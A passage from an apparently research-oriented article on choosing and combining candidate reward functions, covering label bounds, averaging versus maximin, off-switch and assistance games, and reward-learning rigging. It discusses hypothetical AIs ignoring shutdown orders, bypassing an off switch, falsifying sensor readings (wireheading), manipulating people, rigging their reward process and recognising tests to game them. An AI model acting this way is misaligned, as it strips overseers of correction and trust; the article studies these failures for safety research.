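which is the bound that Lee and colleagues prove for their own method. The table shows how many labels it requires for a 5% risk of failure.

| Candidates | Gap of 50 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 877 | 87,641 |
| 1,024 | 85 | 2,125 | 212,408 |
| 1,048,576 | 141 | 3,511 | 351,037 |

Going from two candidates to a million requires only about four times as many labels, while shrinking the gap Δ from 10 points to 1 requires a hundred times as many. A larger set is also more likely to contain a near-copy of the best candidate, which makes the gap small. This is often harmless, because a designer who would accept any candidate within τ of the best can replace Δ with τ in the formula, and near-copies then require no extra labels. But two candidates with almost the same average error can still differ badly on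 rare inputs, and for a reward those may be the inputs that matter most.

The bound also overstates the number of labels needed when one candidate is perfect. University of Washington lecture notes use a similar argument for a finite set that contains a candidate with no errors. The designer can then discard any candidate at its first mistake. A candidate that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs remains after m random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so ln(K/δ)/ε labels are enough to eliminate all the candidates that are at least that bad. For 1,024 candidates and an error rate of 10%, that is 100 labels instead of 2,125, so good coverage also reduces the number of labels needed for selection.

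Most random labels don't help choose between candidates, because the candidates agree on those inputs. Daniels and colleagues call the share of new inputs on which candidates disagree the mix rate. If two candidates have a mix rate of 10% and one of them is always right, a designer needs 29 random labels for a 95% chance of including at least one disputed input. A designer who can see the candidates' predictions can instead pick a disputed input and identify the right candidate with one label.

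With more candidates, the ideal question splits the remaining set in half. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates, and no method can guarantee doing so with fewer. Ten are enough only if the answers are correct and, at every step, there is an input for which half of the remaining candidates output yes. Some sets of candidates have no such inputs. If each of 1,024 candidates outputs yes for one input unique to it and no for all others, a question usually eliminates only one candidate, and the search may take 1,023 questions.

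The corridor with the coin on square 2 or 3 has 1,024 groups of rewards, and the ten questions would be one about each of the ten states. The designer would be labelling every state by hand, so a set that contains every possibility saves no labels. If the algorithm's preferences have already reduced the set to R_coin and R_end, one answer is enough to choose between them.

Lee and colleagues add up the differences between the candidates' predictions on each input and label the inputs with the highest totals. On images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, one label chosen this way was enough to pick the better of two candidates, while random labelling took about 32. However, people can label random inputs before the candidates are trained. Lee and colleagues' method also picks all its questions at once, so with many candidates, several questions may split them in the same way.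 *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by updating a probability for each candidate after every answer. On a collection of 26 tasks, this reduced the labelling needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method.

### What a larger set buys

Learning more candidates raises the chance that one of them is the intended reward. The extra training runs cost far more than the extra labels, because the number of labels needed grows so slowly with K. Suppose that each training run has an independent 1% chance of producing the intended reward. Then 100 runs have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and 300 runs have a 95% chance. If the intended reward makes no errors and every rival errs on at least 10% of inputs, going from 100 to 300 candidates raises the number of random labels needed only from 77 to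 87.

Real learning algorithms produce some candidates far more often than others, and *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses the consequences. If ten candidates take up 99% of the draws, 1,000 draws produce at most 20 different candidates on average. A candidate that appears with probability p takes on the order of 1/p draws to find, and one with probability zero never appears.

Language models were tested on puzzles for which every valid answer could be listed. On puzzles with 125 or 160 valid answers, three leading models of 2025 proposed only valid answers, but they repeated many and found between 58% and 79% of the full set. In a harder task about combining genes, none of seven models found any of the valid formulas with more than three logical operators. Tripling the number of attempts did not reliably help. Asking for formulas of each length let four of the seven find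 some of the longer ones, though two of the strongest models then found fewer answers overall.

So the preference for simple answers that makes a small set of candidates workable can also exclude the intended reward. More labels can't fix this, because if the best candidate in the set is wrong in 30% of new situations, a designer with unlimited labels will confidently choose it and still be wrong that often. Reweighting the candidates instead of picking one can sometimes avoid this problem. Because the choice is limited by the set, Benoit and colleagues regard learning the candidates as the most critical stage, and in their experiments they assume a perfect chooser.

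## Acting on several candidate rewards at once

An agent that acts on a whole set of candidates needs a rule for turning several scores into one decision.

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources. It can spend h units on making humans happy and v units on making videos of happy humans, so h + v = 100. It has two candidate rewards:

R₁ = h

R₂ = 3v

The factor of 3 might mean that videos take few resources to make, so a unit of resources produces three times as much of what R₂ rewards. It might also come from the arbitrary units in which training expressed R₂.

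### Three rules for combining scores

The weighted average is w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, where each weight is the probability that the candidate is the intended reward. With equal weights, this is 0.5h + 1.5v. Moving a unit from humans to videos always adds one point, so the agent moves every unit to videos. It would do the same if it were 70% sure of R₁, because a unit spent on humans would then add 0.7 and a unit spent on videos would add 0.9.

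The sum of logarithms is log R₁ + log R₂ = log h + log v + log 3. An extra unit for humans adds about 1/h, and an extra unit for videos adds about 1/v, so the sum is highest when the two shares are equal. If either share approaches zero, the sum falls without limit. If an agent were 70% sure of R₁ and weighted the logarithms by its probabilities, it would give humans 70 units.

Maximin maximises the lowest score that any candidate gives. As h rises, 3v falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at h = 75 and v = 25.

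| Rule | h | v | Score under R₁ | Score under R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| Sum of logarithms | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Maximin | 75 | 25 | 75 | 75 |

The average gives the highest expected score, 150, compared with 100 for the sum of logarithms and 75 for maximin. But if R₁ is the intended reward, the averaging agent achieves nothing. The other two rules avoid that outcome but have lower expected scores.

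### Why the scale of a reward matters

Two of the three agents act differently when the factor in R₂ changes. Each cell gives the units for humans, then for videos.

| R₂ | Average | Sum of logarithms | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3v | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 25 |
| v | any split | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| v/3 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 25 / 75 |

Averaging favours the candidate with the larger scale, while maximin favours the one with the smaller scale because it needs more resources to reach the same score. Maximising the sum of logarithms gives the same split whatever the scales, because log(cR) = log c + log R and the constant log c is the same for every split. That split does depend on where zero lies. For example, if R₁ also gave 20 points for humans who were already happy, the split would shift to 40/60, but the averaging agent would act as before.

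Training does not always determine the scale of the candidate rewards; demonstrations from a perfect expert, for example, do not. Candidates that give identical scores on the training data share a scale there, but in new situations one may be much easier to push to high values than the others.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, ran into this problem when training agents to act on several moral theories at once. If one theory's values are expressed in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", the second dominates a weighted sum only because its numbers are larger. They doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism and rule-based ethics have a common scale, so they looked for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its probability alone.

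One of their methods, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by how much those scores typically vary between the available actions. In the example, this cancels the factor of 3 and makes an averaging agent indifferent between all splits. But the agent would still give everything to either candidate if that candidate's probability rose to 51%. Adding an action that the agent never takes can also change which of two other actions it chooses.

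Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, Nash voting, gives each theory its own learner, which votes on the theory's behalf from a fixed budget, so nobody has to compare the theories' scores. They found that irrelevant options affected this method less. However, it can miss a good compromise that is no theory's first choice, and a theory gains no extra influence when more is at stake for it.

### The case for caution

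Armstrong's argument for conservative combination rests on diminishing returns: each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the one before. He told AXRP, as in his *Mona Lisa* example, that a vast range of trade-offs between values would produce very good worlds. An agent that gives each candidate a substantial share will probably choose a trade-off in that range, but one that gives everything to the most likely candidate may not.

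Armstrong works out when an agent needs this protection in *When Goodharting is optimal*, a post named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. A robot stands between two squares. One candidate reward gives a point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives a point for each turn on the right. If the robot thinks the left-hand reward is 50.1% likely and maximizes the probability-weighted average of the two, it goes to the left square and stays there forever. Armstrong argues that this is correct if each turn is worth the same as the last. Someone who wanted the right-hand reward, but did not yet know which would turn out more likely, would still prefer a robot that commits to one square over one that wastes turns walking between them.

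The best policy changes if returns diminish even slightly. Suppose that, after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). The same averaging robot should then keep returning to both squares, however unequal their probabilities, as long as neither probability is zero.

So the sum of logarithms is also an average, taken after assuming that each doubling of a candidate's score is worth the same amount. The caution is wasteful unless the intended reward has roughly that shape. The exact shape also matters. With square roots instead of logarithms, the agent in the first example would give humans 25 units and videos 75. A reader of Armstrong's post objected that the shape would be hard to infer, and that the candidates whose returns diminish most slowly would dominate an average. Armstrong answered that rescaling the candidates would keep them from dominating.

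Averaging the rewards can also produce a compromise without diminishing returns, if some option does well under both. Armstrong adds a place where the robot would earn 0.7 points per turn under the left-hand reward and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Its expected score there is 0.60, compared with 0.50 on the left square, so it goes there. But if an option earns 1.5 under one reward and −0.1 under the other, the robot picks it even though this harms the less likely goal.

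Armstrong concludes that averaging the candidate rewards is reasonably safe if the agent uses all of them instead of only the most likely one, puts them on comparable scales and accounts for diminishing returns. The set must also contain the intended reward without penalising it for being complicated, which he considers the hardest condition to meet. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* is less optimistic and withdraws its author's earlier claim that uncertainty over objectives solves the mildest form of the problem.

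Armstrong is more critical of maximin, arguing in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that it throws away what people know about trade-offs. The first example could include an absurd third candidate that rewards statues of happy humans and scores 0.1 points per unit because statues are expensive. Maximin would then need all three scores to be equal, so the agent would spend about 88 units on statues, 9 on humans and 3 on videos, even if it gave the statue candidate a probability of one in a million. At that probability, a weighted sum of logarithms would give statues one millionth of the budget.

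Armstrong adds that anyone with a good reason to fear the worst case can account for it in the average with a heavy penalty. A commenter replied that a driver crossing a minefield should plan for the worst arrangement if an opponent has placed the mines to do the most damage and nobody can predict where. A powerful optimiser that searches for answers a reward model scores too highly is a little like that opponent. This gives some support to pessimistic ensembles, which train language models on the lowest of several scores.

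### Candidates that are opposites

Filan raised a harder case on AXRP. Suppose he wants a high bank balance. One candidate always rewards a high balance. Another rewards a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and rewards a low balance after that. Both fit everything he has done so far. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the candidates are b and −b, where b is the balance, so any change in the balance that raises one reward lowers the other.

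None of the three rules works well. The equal-weight average is zero for every balance, so the agent has no preference among balances. The logarithmic rule is undefined when a reward is negative. Maximin is highest when the balance b is zero, so the agent empties the account.

Armstrong conceded that conservative combination fails for values that are strictly opposed, and repeated that it was a placeholder. The method handles many odd mixtures well enough. For example, an agent that combined human flourishing with a reward for paperclips would produce plenty of both. But the method can't combine flourishing with a reward for extreme suffering.

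His main reply was that such reversals would leave evidence. If Filan wanted his balance to fall at a certain date, he would probably have talked about cashing out, or called Bitcoin evil. Without such evidence, the agent should ignore the reversed candidate, just as people ignore the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue".

This partly brings selection back. The reversed candidate fits the data perfectly, so an agent that ignores it must be rejecting it on other grounds, and Filan asked how anyone would program those grounds. Armstrong first suggested that strange candidates would cancel out, since for each one that suddenly reverses a value there is another that suddenly doubles it. Filan asked why b and −b would not cancel instead, leaving zero. Armstrong answered that ceasing to value human life and valuing it twice as much are equally large departures from valuing it as before, so they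 average out to no change. This holds only for an agent that already treats the earlier value as the centre.

Armstrong then appealed to simplicity, though he did not want to rely on it much, and to the fact that other human values don't reverse for no reason. He also appealed to meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. Most people, if asked, would say they don't want their values to flip when a blockchain grows. A programmer could also write a rule against unexplained reversals by hand. Armstrong accepted that this would put human value judgments into the method, and saw nothing wrong with that if tests showed it worked.

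More cautious rules require the agent to filter its candidates more strictly beforehand. If the reversed candidate has probability q, the average is (1 − 2q)b, so an averaging agent still prefers a high balance as long as the total probability of reversal stays below one half. But a candidate could reverse at any chain length, so small probabilities add up. If the agent gave each new block a 0.1% chance of triggering a reversal, the total would pass one half after 693 blocks, or about five days at Bitcoin's usual pace. By contrast, a single reversed candidate with any nonzero probability is enough to spoil the sum of logarithms and maximin.

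A filter of this kind still requires much less than finding the intended reward, but it can't simply forbid sudden changes. Filan contrasted the growing blockchain with an event that turned off everyone's consciousness. People might keep smiling after such an event, but a reward that had always assigned value to smiling people should change completely. Armstrong agreed that humans find the difference between the two cases obvious, and that seeing it takes human judgment.

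### Deferring to a human

Averaging also hides disagreement among the candidates. An agent that can learn nothing more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average were its one true reward. But if it can still learn, knowing that the candidates disagree gives it a reason to ask.

An assistance game models this situation. A human and an AI receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the reward that determines it, so the AI has to learn from what the human does. The older name is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this type to study whether an AI would let people turn it off. The AI can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off.

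Suppose the AI has two equally likely candidates, and the action is worth 10 under one and −6 under the other. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the AI waits, a rational human allows the action only when it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The AI gains 3 by leaving its off switch alone. In general, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from waiting is

min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

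where E is the AI's expectation and P its probability. Here the two terms are 5 and 3. The gain is positive whenever the AI thinks that the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure that it is good. An AI that kept only the average, 2, would see no reason to wait.

Waiting for the human to decide is worthwhile only if the human is fairly reliable. If the human in this example made the wrong choice with probability e, waiting would be worth 5 − 8e, and the AI would do better to act at once when e exceeded 37.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. A designer could make the AI defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but this would make the AI less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

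Later work found that the result depends on several other simplifications. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to many rounds ("corrigibility" means accepting correction and shutdown). If a human tells the AI to shut down after its first proposal in a game of 100 rounds, the AI learns that the proposal was bad but has 99 rounds left to propose something better, so it does nothing for a round and stays on. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", restores obedience, because "shut down" then implies that no other action is worth trying. If each question takes up the human's time, the AI will also skip some questions and act without permission. In the post, these disobedient agents mostly pause or ask again, and rarely carry out the plan the human has just rejected.

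Private information can also make deference a poor choice. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI has code for deleting files and knows whether the code suits version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only the human knows which version is running. The payoffs are:

| Operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
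| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the AI always waits, the human's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the version 1.0 code without asking and waits only with the version 2.0 code. So the AI should sometimes bypass the off switch, even though both parties want the same thing and the human is perfectly rational. If the AI could tell the human everything it had observed, it could always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that allowing limited communication sometimes makes the best AI defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent in an assistance game will shut down when it should. One condition is that the agent knows what the human has observed.

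### When the intended reward is missing

An agent's reason to wait disappears as it becomes certain which reward is intended. That may be acceptable if the candidates include the intended reward, because the agent should become certain of it. Otherwise, the agent can become just as certain of the wrong reward.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives an order at each step, uses the orders to estimate the human's reward, and then takes the action that scores highest under that estimate. People sometimes give bad orders, so a robot with the right reward model can serve them better by occasionally disobeying. The true reward was a weighted sum of features of each action. When the robot's model lacked some of those features, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order.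 When the model instead included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it did with the true model and still did better than the one that always obeyed.

The robot can follow an order only if some candidate reward makes that order the best action. If none does, the robot treats the order as a human mistake, even when it is right. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of including too many features, so that the candidates cover more possible rewards.

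They also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to take the same action. With an adequate model, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

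*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where learning doesn't help at all. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action whose true value is 2 − 52θ, where θ is a setting that only the human knows. In 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the AI believes the value is 2 + 52θ.

| θ | True value of risky action | Value according to faulty AI | Value of safe action |
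|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −50 | 54 | 1 |

The faulty AI is uncertain between two candidate rewards, but both favour the risky action. Whatever the human orders, the AI can only shift its belief from one candidate to the other, so it goes ahead. It also ignores an order to shut down, because 2 and 54 are both better than 0. The two settings are equally likely, so the AI loses 50 points in 5% of games. This is an average loss of 2.5 points per game, which is more than anyone can win in a game. The theorem about the off switch doesn't apply, because it assumes that the AI's beliefs about the reward are correct.

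Carey then considers an AI that must obey a shutdown order whatever it believes. The human can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. This fails if the faulty AI can avoid the point where the button works. Rewarding the AI for shutting down is no better, because it then shuts down even when nothing is wrong.

Milli and colleagues' test would detect some faulty models, but Carey describes one that it would miss. Suppose the AI represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order during the trial period, passes the test, and then performs the bad action forever. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that keeps working when the rest of the system is wrong.

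*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recorded a debate over whether it is desirable for such agents to treat a shutdown order as evidence. In the discussion below *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one commenter argued that human irrationality matters less than it seems, because an AI that knew exactly how people err could allow for it, and that the serious danger is a wrong model of how people behave or too narrow a set of values. In reply, someone proposed that the AI keep several models of the human as well as several rewards. That widens the set again, but Carey's sign error would be just as harmful if every member of the set shared it.

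A more recent proposal takes shutdown out of the combined score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, summed over time, can meet all five of the usual criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a class where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. It instead ranks several rewards in strict order of priority, so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked safety reward. The designers have to choose the safety rewards and their order in advance, so they must select at least this part of the objective correctly.

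## Ways to choose the intended reward

Every candidate reward fits the training data, so the data can't be used to identify the intended one, even if it is in the set. A procedure for choosing therefore needs another basis. It can favor simple candidates, ask a person about a case on which the candidates disagree, show a person what would count as success under each candidate, use evidence of what people do and say elsewhere, or rely on the judgement of a capable model.

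### Preferring the simplest candidate

Preferring simpler candidates requires no new data. In the usual formal version, each candidate starts with a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a candidate that needs 10 more bits than another starts out 1,024 times less likely. This counts against contrived candidates, such as a reward that reverses when a blockchain reaches a certain length, because the program has to specify that length.

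Choosing the simplest candidate fails when the intended concept is more complicated. Franklin and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns from pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. The simplest rule that fits is to tell white from green, which misclassifies a wolf on grass. They also mention a real classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was detecting the chest drains doctors insert to treat them, so it was useless for finding undiagnosed patients.

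The reward for videos of happy humans has a similar advantage over the reward for happy humans. Armstrong conjectured on AXRP, without a proof, that the intended reward ranks just below the video reward. If so, a designer could choose the intended reward by adding to the preference for simplicity one rule that discards any candidate that rewards a measurement instead of the thing it measures. Researchers call it "wireheading" when an agent earns its reward by taking over the measurement. For example, an AI meant to lower carbon dioxide levels could falsify a few sensor readings instead. Armstrong hopes to define wireheading without mentioning human values, since the measuring device is usually a much smaller part of the world than what it measures. He gave 40% odds that a clear enough formula exists.

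How well discarding the video reward works depends largely on how much simpler the intended reward is than the remaining candidates. If it is 10 bits simpler than its nearest remaining rival, it is favoured over that rival by 1,024 to 1. If a hundred muddled candidates are about as simple as the intended reward, the rule does little to single it out.

### When people's mistakes are unknown too

Choosing the simplest reward has a different problem when an AI infers the reward from behaviour, because people don't always do what is best by their own standards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as two unknown parts, a reward R and a planner p that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R)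 = π.

Take a woman who intends every evening to go running and usually stays on the sofa. All five of these pairs produce exactly her behaviour:

| Reward | Planner | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Health matters more than an evening's comfort | Mostly sensible, but gives in to temptation | She wants to run and often fails |
| 0 for everything | Produces her behaviour whatever the reward | She wants nothing |
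| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants everything she does |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hates everything she does |
| The first reward with its sign reversed | The first planner, aiming for the lowest reward | She wants to be unhealthy but aims for the opposite |

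Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't distinguish between the pairs of planner and reward function that fit her behavior. In the corridor example, moving the coin was enough to distinguish between the candidate rewards.

Their argument that the odd pairs are simple takes two steps. Anyone who has a program for a compatible pair can compute the behaviour by running the planner on the reward, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where c is the length of a short piece of extra code. Conversely, the planner that ignores its reward is just the behaviour with a short wrapper around it. If we call this planner p_π, then K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c. Together these give

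K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + 2c

for every compatible pair, including the sensible one. The third and fourth pairs in the table are close to the minimum for the same reason. The fifth needs only two minus signs, so it is about as complex as the first.

This shows that the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main evidence is that a sensible account of a person contains many arbitrary details. In one experiment on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, between cultures and within them, and some change their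 minds after hearing an argument.

Any policy the AI follows could fall far short. Under at least one compatible reward, its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward.

One reply is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and point out that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0. But the inventor would already have to know the sensible pair. In ordinary languages, the operations used in the argument, such as adding a minus sign or finding the largest of several numbers, take very little code.

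Others have suggested measuring simplicity differently. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't help either, because no reward is simpler than zero. Limiting only the planner's complexity fails because a planner that picks the highest immediate reward is very simple. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the second, third and fourth pairs, but it would still allow hybrids that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another elsewhere. It also wouldn't exclude the fifth pair if it allowed the first, because the minus signs hardly change the complexity of either part.

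People work out each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, would settle the rest.

The logistic formula in standard reward models already assumes that people more often choose the answer they value more. The opposite assumption, with the formula σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), would fit the same choices equally well and give the same scores with their signs reversed. Few designers would hesitate to choose the first assumption. Applying it to all of the woman's choices together rules out the fourth and fifth pairs in the table. It doesn't rule out the second or third, because a woman who wants nothing, or wants whatever she does, never makes a mistake. Excluding those pairs requires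 a further assumption, for example that people sometimes fail to do what they want.

Looking inside the decision-maker might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a hand that only one possible hand could beat. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites but produce the same action. If Alice were a program, an observer could tell from her code whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the variable names meant what they appeared to mean. A human brain has no variable names, so the observer would first have to find out what its parts represent.

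### Asking about a disputed case

A person's answer provides information that no measure of simplicity can. If two candidates disagree about a case that the person understands, one answer is enough to distinguish between them. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is one such case. The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates.

Asking a human to choose between reward models requires a way to show them where the models conflict. A reader who commented on Armstrong's proposal in 2022 was fairly hopeful that an AI could generate several candidates and detect a conflict between them, but much less sure what should happen next. With an image classifier, the designer can print out some pictures. In a future general AI, the candidates might disagree about abstract and inscrutably complicated parts of the AI's model of the world, and it is hard to see how to write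 code that asks a person about those. One solution the reader considered was to motivate the AI to find out what the human wants and let it use its own intelligence to frame the question. But then the question can't safeguard that part of the AI's motivation, because it works only if the motivation is already right.

Filan raised a similar problem on AXRP. He said he couldn't show Armstrong a fully worked-out world with a longer blockchain, because producing one would require solving difficult computational problems. Armstrong replied that he had understood the description anyway. So a verbal description can sometimes replace a picture, but only when people have words for the concept. It would not help with the concepts that worried the 2022 reader unless someone could translate them.

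People can also answer wrongly, or answer questions they have no view on. Armstrong mentions that an AI could generalise an idealised form of human feedback, giving weight to the answers people would give under good conditions. The AI would then have to extrapolate the concept of "good conditions" too. He told AXRP that if you already have a person's true values, it is easy to say when their feedback is reliable, because reliable feedback points towards those values.

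### Showing what each candidate would count as success

Labelling a disputed case tells a person little about what a candidate would do elsewhere. A designer could instead show people the outcomes that each candidate scores highest. For the lung classifier, this would mean sorting the images by score. A radiologist might notice if many of the top images showed chest drains, even without anyone having thought to ask about them. For the corridor, the designer would watch one agent stand on the coin and another stand at the right-hand end with the coin behind it.

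This adds more information about the candidates than about the person's values. It is most useful for flaws the person would recognise at once but would never have predicted.

Choosing a reward by inspecting its results is least reliable when the highest-scoring outcomes are also the most misleading. Suppose designers inspect the results of the two happy-humans rewards through a camera feed. A perfect synthetic video of a smiling person looks the same as real footage, so both candidates appear to succeed. To tell them apart, the designers would have to observe the world directly instead of through the feed, which is the same problem the evaluator with the log file had. Success is also hard to show when it takes decades or involves a whole society. People would then have to judge from a summary, and whoever wrote it could influence their choice.

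### Using what people do and say elsewhere

An AI that has to extend a value to a new situation can look for evidence in people's other values, their statements and their meta-preferences, as Armstrong suggested for the blockchain example.

Armstrong accepts that his result with Mindermann applies here too. Statements are behaviour, and they are evidence about values only under an assumption about how what people say relates to what they value. With such an assumption, "I wouldn't want my values to flip" counts against every candidate that flips them. He suggests scoring each extrapolation on several criteria, including simplicity, the absence of unexplained reversals and agreement with people's estimated meta-preferences, and choosing the one with the best total.

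He had not settled how to weigh ordinary preferences against meta-preferences. One could start from the ordinary preferences and fit them within the meta-preferences, or start from the meta-preferences and extend the ordinary ones to match. He told the AXRP podcast that some of these methods might break immediately, and that nobody yet knew which would work better.

Designers also add evidence of this kind without noticing. Armstrong's example is a filter that treats articles written as lists as probable clickbait. "Clickbait" means something that attracts attention without being good for people, so the programmer has built a judgement about what is good for people into a rule that looks purely technical. Two designers with different values could therefore write different filters, each believing they were only describing a format.

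This kind of evidence is unreliable when people's stated values are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values depended on the order of the questions. It is also unreliable when the AI can change what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they really like the product.

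An AI that is uncertain about its objective could even have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose that leaving them alone is worth 10. The AI could instead push them into pursuing some easy goal, and it gives a 5% chance to the interpretation on which they would then truly want that goal. If success is worth 400 on that interpretation and nothing on the other, manipulation has an expected value of 0.05 × 400 = 20, so the AI manipulates them. It does this because of an interpretation it considers very unlikely, since it could choose a goal that would be worth a lot if that interpretation were correct.

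### Letting a capable model judge

A capable language model has learned a lot about how people use words. It wouldn't need an explanation of why a synthetic video of a smile isn't a happy person. Franklin and colleagues argue that an AI should reason about the principles behind its task, in a way that people would find appropriate, instead of relying on whatever correlated with the right answers in training. A model could do this for far more cases than people could label, including cases too complicated to show people.

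A model's knowledge is about what people generally mean, so it may be wrong about what its particular designers meant. It can also misjudge its own situation. OpenAI describes a test in which the intended behaviour is to refuse dangerous instructions. A model may recognise that this is a test of alignment but wrongly conclude that it will score well by following every instruction. By the end of one type of training, OpenAI's researchers found reasoning about tests and rewards so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

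A model could also understand perfectly what its designers meant and still report another reading if its training had rewarded that. The 2022 reader's objection applies here too. If the judge and the agent are the same model, the model's judgement can't serve as a check on its motives.

### Why the learner must not steer the choice

Designers usually learn a reward first and then train an agent on it. If the agent is already pursuing its reward while that reward is still being chosen, it may prefer some choices to others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that limit this.

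Let h be the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and let μ be the environment, including facts that the agent doesn't know. A learning process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward (or at least its probabilities), and the agent's history only helps it find out those facts. A process is unriggable if, at every point, the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

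Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, and settles the question by asking one parent. Becoming a banker is easy and earns 10 under the banker reward. Becoming a doctor earns only 1 under the doctor reward. The type of process depends on what the parents would answer:

| What the child expects | Type of process |
|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, equally likely to be either | Uninfluenceable |
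| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother reduces both rewards by one point. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though asking her is worse by both a banker's and a doctor's standards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses an option that is worse under every candidate reward. They also prove that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards would make the agent choose such an option.

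Unriggable processes also have problems. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The reward for a white win and the reward for a black win each remain 50% likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

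Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid where they lost 0.1 points per move and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking. Without an answer, its learning process left each of the two rewards at 50% probability, so it went straight to the banker's money and expected 4.9 points. Under the correct reward, it earned −0.1 when it could have earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he stood nearer. It expected 5.2 points but earned 2.45 under the correct reward.

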